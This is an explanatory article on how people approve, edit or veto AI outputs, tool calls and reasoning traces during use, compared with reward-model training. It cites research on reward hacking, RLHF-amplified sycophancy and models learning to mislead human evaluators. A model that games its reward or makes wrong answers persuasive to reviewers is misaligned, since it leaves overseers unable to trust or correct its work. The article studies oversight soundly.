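# Human approval, editing and veto of AI outputs and reasoning during use

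## What users can approve, edit or stop while a model works

People who use an AI system can intervene before its work takes effect. They can allow or refuse an action that the system proposes, rewrite a draft, or change the written reasoning that leads to an answer. In some research systems they can also correct values that the model computes internally. These interventions happen at inference time, when people use a trained model and its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, so they change one piece of work but not the model. This makes them different from the ratings that developers collect to train a reward model, which scores outputs to guide further training.

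### How a model produces text and actions

A language model works from its context, a stretch of text that holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user or the software has added. From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. For an input x, the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ is the product of the steps:

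P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs for a given input. Each token depends on all the text before it, so if someone changes a sentence halfway through, the model generates the rest from the edited text. This does not guarantee that the rest will change much, or in the direction the editor wanted.

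Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube". A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The trace is part of the model's context, so the answer can depend on it as it can on any other text there. The trace may or may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

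An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a mail program. The model writes a tool call, which contains the name of the tool and its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Ordinary software reads the call, runs it and puts the result back into the context. A developer can make the system wait for a person before it runs the call. Without such a stop, the agent carries on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent.

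### Five places to step in

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to cancel her newspaper subscription. The mailbox holds receipts from the same publisher for the newspaper and for a crossword app she wants to keep. The assistant has to find the receipts, work out which contract she means, draft a message to the publisher and send it. If it chooses the crossword app because that receipt is the most recent, she has five chances to correct the mistake.

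Before acting, an assistant may list its steps for the user to review: search for the publisher, open the latest receipt, write a cancellation, send it. Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI shows such a list in plain language. The user can edit it directly or by message, and execution starts only when she accepts it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). In the paper's example, someone wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to look on Amazon, and a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. Changing the plan at this stage loses no work, because the agent hasn't started. But a user who has forgotten which receipt is the latest may see "open the latest receipt" as harmless and approve it.

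The reasoning trace is more explicit. It might contain the sentence "The latest receipt is for the crossword app, so this is the subscription to cancel", which the user could delete or rewrite before the assistant continues. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that displays the trace as a tree of short topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before the model writes its response. Hippo also stops when it needs clarification from the user.

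Internal concepts and features are harder to see. A model computes long lists of numbers between its input text and output tokens. In a concept bottleneck model, developers give some of those numbers a human-readable meaning and make the output depend on them. For example, a receipt classifier built this way might compute a value for "newspaper", and a user who saw that the value was wrong could overwrite it, which is called a concept intervention. Researchers can also find an activation pattern that accompanies a topic or trait in an ordinary language model and raise or lower it, which is called feature steering. The mailbox example fits these techniques only loosely, since a person who wants to cancel a newspaper is unlikely to do it by changing activations.

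When the user reaches the draft, she is again reviewing something familiar. The draft is a request to the publisher to end the crossword contract, and she replaces one product name with another. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface for this kind of task. The interface shows the inbox and the agent's reply side by side, and the user can edit single paragraphs, delete them or request a rewrite. The paper demonstrates it in three walkthroughs, without a controlled user study, so it shows that such editing is possible but not how well people do it.

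The last step is sending the message, which AgentClick holds until the user confirms. An approval gate is a point where the system halts until a person allows, changes or rejects the next step. Its most common form is the permission prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during operation in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. The gate matters most for steps that nobody can undo. Once the publisher has the email, the user can only try to correct it with a second message.

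These places differ in what they let the user see. A prompt that shows only the publisher's address and a "send" button hides the mistake, because the address is correct for both products. The draft shows the wrong product, but not why the model chose it. The trace may show why, but the user has to read much more.

### Approval, edit and veto as operations

Approving a proposed output or action lets it take effect unchanged, while vetoing it stops it from taking effect. Interrupting a run works as a veto on the remaining steps but leaves the completed ones in place.

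An edit replaces part of the state from which the model continues. If a user replaces the first k tokens of an output, y₁ … yₖ, with other text z, the model samples the continuation from P(· | x, z) instead of P(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ), where x is the prompt. In a concept intervention, the user changes an internal value, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it.

In working software, a single response from the user can combine these operations. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page, which documents a widely known library for building agents, defines three responses to a tool call. "Approve" runs the call with its original arguments, so an email goes out as written. "Edit" lets the reviewer change the arguments, such as the recipient, before the call runs. "Reject" skips the call and returns the reviewer's reason to the model as an error message. A rejection with the reason "cancel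 the newspaper, keep the crossword app" therefore both vetoes the call and adds to the model's context. If the reviewer gives no reason, the model has no information about what to change and may well propose the same cancellation again.

When a reviewer edits a tool call, the model's earlier message still contains the original call. By default, LangChain adds a note to the context stating that a reviewer replaced the call, describing what ran instead, and instructing the model not to issue the original again. The documentation still advises small changes, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. In the mailbox case, a correct email about the newspaper could be followed by a second one that cancels the crossword app after all.

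### Trust, trustworthiness, appropriate reliance and alignment

If a company adds these controls and its users then say they trust the assistant more, their answers do not show that the assistant has become better or that people use it more wisely.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) draws on philosophy and psychology to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whatever a person trusts. Both depend on the task. The user may trust the assistant to search her mailbox but refuse to let it send anything. The assistant's trustworthiness is how often it is right and safe, which here means how often it picks the correct contract without doing any damage. A tester could measure that without asking users for their opinions.

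In Pang and colleagues' study of Hippo, sixteen participants said they had more control over the reasoning, and more confidence in their final decision, than with a plainer editable interface. These reports describe attitudes and can't establish whether the participants decided well. More confidence is harmful when the decision is bad.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or letting its output stand. People with no alternative can rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Reliance is appropriate when people accept the output where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and they argue that trust scores cannot replace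 such measurements.

Counting approvals can be a misleading way to compare reviewers, as a hypothetical example shows. An assistant proposes 100 cancellations, of which 90 are right. One user approves all of them. She makes 90 correct decisions, but only because the assistant was right 90 times, and she catches none of the ten errors. Another user rejects eight of the ten wrong proposals and, by mistake, five of the right ones. He judges 93 proposals correctly, and his detection rate, the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches, is 80%. Yet the first user would look better on a count of approvals, with 100 to his 87.

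A record of which outputs people accepted does not distinguish those who followed the system from those who would have given the same answer anyway, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Some experimenters therefore collect an initial answer and count how often participants switch to the system's. This still does not show why participants decided as they did, a gap that *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) identifies in behavioural measures generally. If the user rejects the crossword email because she dislikes its greeting, a scorer will count a correct rejection, but she will probably approve the next wrong email if its greeting is nicer.

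Alignment is about whether the result matches what the user or others it affects want. (The Singapore Consensus uses the word for making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.) If the assistant cancels the newspaper without error, but the user's brother has been reading it on the same account, the result is bad for him. This is so even though the assistant followed the instruction faithfully and the user was right, by any ordinary scoring, to accept its work. She could not have corrected this by looking harder for errors in the email.

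*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. In those cases, nobody can score a user's acceptance of advice as right or wrong, so the concept of appropriate reliance does not apply. One can still ask about alignment, meaning whether the advice fits the values of the person who has to live with it.

### Noticing the fault and acting on the correction

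Every benefit of stepping in depends on two conditions. The person must notice what is wrong, and the system must act on the correction.

Both have counterparts in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a broader account of when a human supervisor can reliably reduce risk. Its conditions include epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and the available remedies), causal power (the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects), self-control and fitting intentions. In the mailbox case, the user's intentions are hardly in doubt, since the subscription is her own. Self-control matters because it includes the capacity to keep paying attention, and a user whose attention has drifted will not notice the wrong product name.

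Some controls only appear to give users causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give the example of stop buttons that do not work. The LangChain documentation describes a similar case. A developer can write a rule that decides which tool calls need review, and the software checks the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer asks for review, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. In our example, the user would have seen the mistake and clicked "reject", but the publisher would still have received the email.

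A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, d the detection rate, f the share of sound outputs that the person wrongly "corrects", and c the probability that the system acts on a correction. If each correction that takes effect turns a faulty output into a sound one, or a sound one into a faulty one, the gain in the share of sound results is

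c · [p · d − (1 − p) · f]

The user who judged 93 of 100 proposals correctly had p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and f = 5/90. With c = 1, the gain is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, or three more correct decisions per 100 proposals. With c = 0.5, it falls to 0.015. If he had wrongly rejected ten sound proposals, the gain would have been negative, and a more obedient system would have increased the loss.

Experiments rarely measure all of these quantities together. Many replace the person with a simulated corrector, a program that usually has access to the right answer. This fixes d at 1 and f at 0, so the experiment measures how the system responds to perfect corrections. Experiments in which real people look for faults, but no system continues from their corrections, measure d and f but not c.

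## How intervening in one case differs from training a reward model

If the user in the mailbox case corrects the draft, the model doesn't change, so it will still tend to pick the latest receipt for the next customer who has two. A developer who wants to remove that tendency for everyone can change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to do this using human judgements. People compare outputs in advance, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

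### From pairs of outputs to a reward

Developers collect prompts and have the model write at least two replies to each. An annotator reads a pair and marks the better reply. For a cancellation request, one reply might be a curt email that names the right product and the other a courteous email that names none. The mark records which reply won but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as compressing a judgement with many aspects into one comparison, which makes it hard for the reward model to infer which quality decided it.

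The reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y). Developers often connect these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. If y₁ is the reply that the annotator chose, the loss for that pair is

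−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. A one-point lead for the chosen reply gives a loss of 0.31, while a one-point lead for the rejected reply gives a loss of 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A high reward means that a reply would probably be preferred to the alternatives, all of which may be wrong.

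### From the reward to a new policy

In the second stage the language model samples replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the score were the only aim, the best policy would produce the top-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

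E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation E runs over replies drawn from the new policy π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same replies. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

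At the optimum, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds relative to another reply by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum.

Some developers train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this by solving the formula above for r and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula for the optimum is the same when the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

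### Labels on single steps of reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and comparing whole replies does not show where the fault is. In process supervision, annotators or other judges label each step of the reasoning, whereas outcome supervision uses only the result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) credits Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with the argument that step labels can pinpoint errors, even when the final answer is right.

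In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared reward models trained on step labels with ones trained on two kinds of outcome label. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained several series of models on identical solutions, varying only the supervision. Step labels did better than both kinds of outcome label at every amount of data. A larger reward model supplied the step labels in this comparison, so the results show the effect of the kind of label but not how well people produce step labels. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Bamba and colleagues altered reasoning traces and found that such reward models can still give fluent but corrupted steps a high score.

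A step label applies to the same text that a user might change with a trace edit. But if an annotator marks the mailbox assistant's step about the latest receipt as wrong, the trace doesn't change. The label is used in training, which changes the weights.

### The same judgement made in one case

| | Training a reward model | Intervening during use |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, and through them the policy | The context, or which action may take effect |
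| Cases affected | All later uses of the trained model | Usually one piece of work |
| When people judge | Before the case arises, on sample prompts | While the case is open |
| Who judges | Often hired annotators | Often the user or someone responsible for the result |
| What they know | The prompt and the replies on the screen | Often the purpose and circumstances too |
| Typical failure | Training exploits errors in the reward and spreads the result | The person misses the fault, or the system does not act on the correction |

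An intervention can affect many cases without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes a correction within one conversation from a change to a stored prompt, which affects every later answer that uses the prompt. If the user writes "always cancel the most recent subscription" into the assistant's permanent instructions, the assistant will repeat her mistake next month. A developer can also collect approvals and edits and train on them later.

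The person who judges an output during use usually knows more about the case than an annotator does. The mailbox user knows which subscription she wants to keep, whereas an annotator who sees two polite emails has to guess. But being involved in the case can also bias a person's judgement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who judge replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may favour a reply that confirms it. If they are right, the same bias should affect a user who approves answers to her own questions.

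Judgements made in advance have their own problems, including inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how consistently annotators had rated items in two public datasets. In one, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

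The inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This evidence is limited because the 281 paired ratings come from only three pairs of prompts, and an annotator whose scores vary may still rank two replies the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better, and leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

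Random mistakes do less damage in training than at an approval gate, because training averages over many judgements. Suppose that every annotator would prefer reply A to reply B on reflection, but a quarter of their labels are mistaken. A still wins 75% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward puts A ahead by log 3, or about 1.1 points. At the gate, if a reviewer approves a wrong email by mistake, it gets sent, because there are no other judgements to average out the error. Biases that people share don't average out in either setting, and if a reward model learns them, it passes them on to every user.

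### Redrawing until a person approves

In one case the two kinds of feedback lead to exactly the same probabilities. Suppose a reviewer either approves a reply or rejects it, and after each rejection the software draws a new reply from the unchanged policy. Let a(y) be the chance that the reviewer approves reply y. On any draw, the chance that the model produces y and the reviewer approves it is π₀(y) · a(y). The chance that a draw ends in approval of some reply is the sum of these products over all replies:

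A = Σ π₀(y) · a(y)

The process reaches draw k only after k − 1 rejections, which has probability (1 − A)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up over all draws, the chance that y is the reply that finally goes out is

π₀(y) · a(y) · [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = π₀(y) · a(y) / A

The average number of draws is 1/A.

Setting r(y) = log a(y) and β = 1 in the formula for the reward-trained optimum gives π₀(y) · a(y) / Z, because exp(log a(y)) = a(y). Here Z equals A. Korbak and colleagues make this link in their appendix, where they interpret the reward as the log probability that a text is acceptable. They list discarding and redrawing as another way to sample from such a target.

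Three hypothetical drafts in the mailbox case show the effect. The first is vague and names no product. The second is clumsy but cancels the newspaper. The third is polished, quotes an order number and cancels the crossword app.

| Draft | Probability from the model | Chance of approval | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Clumsy, correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
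| Polished, wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The products add up to A = 0.36, so the reviewer reads 2.8 drafts on average. The share of correct emails rises from 30% to 42%, but the share that cancel the wrong contract also rises, from 10% to 25%. A policy trained to the optimum with rewards log 0.2, log 0.5 and log 0.9 would send the three drafts in the same proportions without review. Both methods increase the share of any draft that people approve more often than average, whether or not it is correct.

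The match depends on several assumptions. The reviewer's chance of approving a given reply must not change as they review more drafts, but approval fatigue would change it. The reward must also equal log a(y), up to a constant. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons recovers that reward only if annotators choose between two replies in proportion to each reply's chance of approval, which real annotators may not do. Under that rule, they would choose the polished draft over the vague one 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, of the time.

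Experiments with people suggest that a persuasive wrong reply is a realistic worry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. After reward training, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs, while correctness barely changed.

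Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of those wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model made for the question-answering task. The models were small by current standards and evaluators had tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Still, the result suggests that reward training can make the remaining errors harder for a reviewer to catch during use.

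### Optimising harder against the same judgement

A company might respond to the wrong cancellations by requiring a second approval. Suppose the second reviewer judges independently, with the same approval chances as the first, and the software redraws until both approve. Each draft then passes with probability a(y)², and the final shares become 0.13, 0.42 and 0.45. The polished wrong email, at 0.45, is now the most common result. Reward training with r = log a and β = 0.5 gives the same shares, and at β = 0.25 the wrong email's share reaches 0.77. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help. If she checks the receipt and approves the wrong draft only 10% of the time, but otherwise judges like the first reviewer, the shares are 0.22, 0.69 and 0.08.

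Reward over-optimisation occurs when optimisation raises the measured score but lowers the quality that the score should track. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the standard demonstration to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained against an imperfect reward model and measured quality with a stronger one, which stood in for human judgement. Quality fell once optimisation passed some point.

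*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 examples compared before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A reviewer who judged them by appearance would probably have approved more of them.

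A reward can look sound on ordinary outputs and still fail in this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example in which the reward ranks two common replies correctly but gives its highest score to a third, which is the least acceptable and has a probability of 2%. A test on typical replies would seldom include that third reply, but training against the reward makes it more common. Developers can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

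Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then drew several ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. Drawing more replies increased agreement with the false belief on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the rest.

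Over-optimisation can occur even when the weights stay fixed, as they do in best-of-n. Using a reward model in place of human judgement, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found that quality rose and then fell in some runs as n grew. Their theory also allows quality to improve steadily, decline immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on where the score is wrong. Automatically filtering replies before selection may not solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes how unsafe replies can pass an imperfect filter and then be selected because they score well on the measure used for selection.

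Redrawing until one person approves selects less strongly than best-of-n. It stops at the first approved reply, and the probability that y is the final reply stays at π₀(y) · a(y) / A however many drafts the person reads. In best-of-n, a larger n more strongly favours the replies with the highest scores, including those whose scores are most inflated.

### A single veto and an edit

If the software does not redraw after a veto, the vague email in the three-draft example goes out 12% of the time, the correct one 15% and the wrong one 9%. In the remaining 64% of cases, the reviewer vetoes the draft and nothing is sent. The chance of cancelling the crossword app drops slightly, from 10% to 9%, whereas redrawing raised it to 25%. However, the right cancellation goes out only half as often as it would with no reviewer. A single veto therefore suits actions for which doing nothing is safe. Reward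 training over the same three drafts cannot create a chance of sending nothing, because it always divides the whole probability among them, unless developers add "send nothing" as a fourth option and reward it.

The equivalence also does not cover a veto given with a reason. The reason enters the context, so the model no longer draws from the distribution that produced the first draft, and the formula for redrawing does not apply. If the model takes the reason into account, the user may need only one more draft.

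An edit can add text that the model would almost never have written. Suppose the user wants the email to say that her brother will read the newspaper until 30 June and that the contract should end after that. The mailbox contains nothing about this, so the model might produce such an email once in a million draws. She can edit the draft to say this in a few seconds. If she instead vetoed every other draft, she would need about a million drafts on average. Reward training with β = 1 would give this email half of the total probability only if its reward were about 13.8 points above that of all other drafts. If the training learned from sampled replies, those samples would almost never include this email.

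Her edit also contains more information than an approval or a comparison. Each of those is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit, while the edit shows which words were wrong and what should replace them.

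## Editing the written reasoning

The mailbox user can make a trace edit instead of correcting the draft. She changes the sentence in the written reasoning where the model chooses the crossword app because its receipt is the latest, and the model continues from there. If this works, one short correction fixes the draft and everything else the model derives from that step.

Users usually correct a model by letting it finish, telling it what is wrong and waiting for a new answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Deep Interaction* that models often admit the mistake and then repeat it in the same step. Researchers have built several systems that let people correct the written reasoning directly instead.

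### Finding the passages worth correcting

Reading every trace takes time, so a system needs some way to direct people to the likely errors. An early attempt is the Manual Correction System, which Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, built around GPT-3. For each question the model writes five traces, each ending in an answer. The software measures how much the answers disagree:

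DE = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of the traces that end in answer a. If all five traces give the same answer, the "diversity entropy" is 0. A three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. People see only the 40% of questions with the highest entropy, and for each one they correct the model's most probable trace.

A person can modify, delete or add a sentence in the model's written reasoning. In one example, the model adds 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones to get 303, and the person changes the sum to 383. In another, a question about oranges also mentions a purchase of sweets, and the person deletes the sentence in which the model subtracts the sweets from the oranges. The model then answers again with the corrected reasoning in its prompt.

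Disagreement among the traces is a useful sign of error on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five traces agreed for 19% of the questions. The model's first answer was right for 93% of those and for 48% of the rest. On StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer depends on several facts, the traces agreed for 66% of the questions, but a third of the agreed answers were wrong, and the filter does not flag those errors for people to check.

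Correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 61.6%. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 75.4%, and on one that involves tracking coin flips, it stayed at 81.4%. When Cai and colleagues had people check every trace, accuracy reached 93.8% on the letter task and remained 81.4% on the coin task. On GSM8K it reached 63.8%, which left more than a third of the answers wrong.

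Modifying, adding or deleting a sentence could not repair 478 of the 568 errors (84%) on GSM8K, and such errors were the majority on nine of the twelve datasets. These counts contradict the paper's claim that correcting single sentences fixes most faulty traces. In the cases that could not be repaired, the model had misread the question, chosen the wrong formula or put the whole argument together wrongly. Editing a sentence helps when the plan is sound but contains a slip, such as a wrong sum.

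Cai and colleagues also try to weigh the benefit of correction against its cost. They treat user satisfaction as a function of the amounts of human labour, x₁, and model use, x₂:

u(x₁, x₂) = x₁ᶜ · x₂ᵈ, subject to p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = m

where p₁ and p₂ are prices and m is the budget. The best choice spends the share c/(c + d) of the budget on people. With the fitted exponents, 1.94 for people and 2.05 for the model, that is 49%. This form of function fixes the share whatever either input costs. It also assigns zero satisfaction to using the model alone, although the five people who supplied the ratings were fairly satisfied with that option.

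By the paper's own figures, the correction system was faster than a person working alone on a set of simple equation problems, but cost about four times as much. The person cost 12.5 cents per question, took 60 seconds and got 93.2% right. The system cost 50.5 cents, took 17 seconds and got 92.5% right. Human labour made up only 2.5 cents of the system's cost, and the rest paid for repeated runs of the model. GPT-3 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens at the time, and a cheaper model would lower the system's cost relative to a person's.

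Hippo, the prototype that displays the trace as a tree, identifies places in a single trace where the user could contribute. Pang and colleagues use GPT-4o to divide the reasoning into topics and mark passages that involve uncertainty, preferences or personal experience. For example, if the reasoning about a holiday raises the question of budget, Hippo stops and lets the user state it. An early version stopped at every node, which demanded too much attention. The later version also drops questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

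This method works better for filling gaps in what the model has been told about the user than for catching confident mistakes. The sentence about the latest receipt contains no sign of doubt and no mention of a preference, so a system like Hippo might well miss it.

### How the correction reaches the model

Hippo replaces the original trace with the edited one. It sends the user's question and the edited reasoning to the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with the reasoning enclosed in the markers that normally surround the model's own thinking. The model writes its answer from there.

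Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a model given a lightly edited reasoning trace may repeat its original mistake. Their system, Deep Interaction, therefore turns the edit into a new prompt. The software compares the original and edited versions and divides the trace into the text before the edit, the edit, and the text after it. It removes stock phrases and masks numbers in the first part, puts emphasis marks around the edit, and keeps only any headings from the last part. A second language model, the "reprompter", condenses the result. The solving model then receives this prompt with the original question, but without the earlier conversation.

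In one of the paper's examples, two connected objects that weigh 10 and 6 newtons hang from a string over pulleys. The model assumed that they were at rest and averaged the weights to get a tension of 8 newtons. The user removed the later steps and wrote that the heavier object pulls the lighter one along, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 newtons divides between them according to mass. The lighter object's share is 4 · 6/16 = 1.5 newtons, so the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 newtons. The model then solved the problem in one attempt, though the edit had supplied most of the method and the model only had to finish the calculation.

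*CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking public claims in which the user edits the reasoning trace indirectly, through comments in ordinary language. One model retrieves evidence, and another reasons about it, proposes a label such as "mostly false" and writes an explanation. A fact-checker reads the result and comments on it. A small editor model then decides whether each comment calls for removing a step, modifying one or adding guidance to the end of the trace. For modifications and guidance, the editor drafts several versions and a reward model picks one.

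The software discards the old verdict and the marker that ended the reasoning. The main model then continues from the edited trace and reaches a new verdict. The fact-checker can comment again. In the paper's example, the model relied on an inauthentic source and treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. A fact-checker could ask the system to drop the source and add the distinction between the two bans.

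In both Deep Interaction and Co-FactChecker, another model processes the person's correction before it reaches the model that answers, and can distort it. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 617 of the reprompter's rewrites, and it classified 87.2% of them as faithful to the edit. The solving model made the intended correction in 89.0% of the faithful cases and 69.6% of the others.

### The argument that deletion beats dialogue

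Sahnan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why editing should work better than dialogue. Suppose the trace contains an error e on which the conclusion depends. Let s be everything in the context when the model decides, L(s) the expected loss from that decision, and L* the lowest loss that any context without e can achieve. The crucial assumption is that, as long as e remains in the context and influences the decision,

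L(s) ≥ L* + β, with β > 0

In dialogue the user can only add text, so e stays in the context and the loss is at least L* + β, however much information the user's reply carries. A user who can edit the trace can delete e, and the loss can then fall to L* if one of the available edits produces the best context without e. For example, if L* were a 2% chance of cancelling the wrong subscription and β were 5 percentage points, no reply could bring the chance below 7%.

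The proof is short because most of its conclusion is already contained in the assumption that a retained error always imposes a loss. The proof only has to add that dialogue retains the error, so the result depends mainly on whether the assumption is true.

Sahnan and colleagues say that researchers can measure the error's influence by removing it and checking whether the decision changes, but a changed decision doesn't show that the error was harmful. If the user replies "No, the other one", the model needs the old sentence about the crossword app to work out what she means, so deleting it could make the decision worse. To establish the assumption, researchers would have to show that no possible reply brings the loss down to L*. An ideal reasoner could disregard a sentence that the user had refuted, so its β would be zero. The assumption therefore describes a weakness of particular models,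 which better models may not share.

The theorem also compares the best possible edit with the best possible reply, but it does not show that an editor will find that edit. The paper acknowledges that its editor has the same limited capacity to take in feedback as a model in dialogue. The argument does not apply in the same way when chat software drops earlier reasoning traces from the context, although an error repeated in the answer could remain.

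One experiment by Sahnan and colleagues bears on the assumption. They ran a version of Co-FactChecker that could add guidance but not remove or modify any step, so the errors stayed in the trace. They scored its labels by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect labelling. On one dataset this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the full system and 0.24 for dialogue. On the other it scored 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the full system and 0.28 for dialogue.

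When the system deleted nothing, it kept between half and three-quarters of its lead over dialogue. A version that could remove and modify steps but not append guidance did no better, scoring 0.25 and 0.31. The differences are too small to rule out real harm from retained errors, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from something other than deletion. It may come from placing the guidance inside one continuous trace, where the model continues reasoning from it.

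### Results with simulated correctors

The largest comparisons between trace edits and dialogue rely on simulated correctors that have access to reference answers.

| Test | Model alone | Dialogue | Trace edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM20K, pass rate after one round | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% |
| Gaokao-MM, pass rate after one round | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% |
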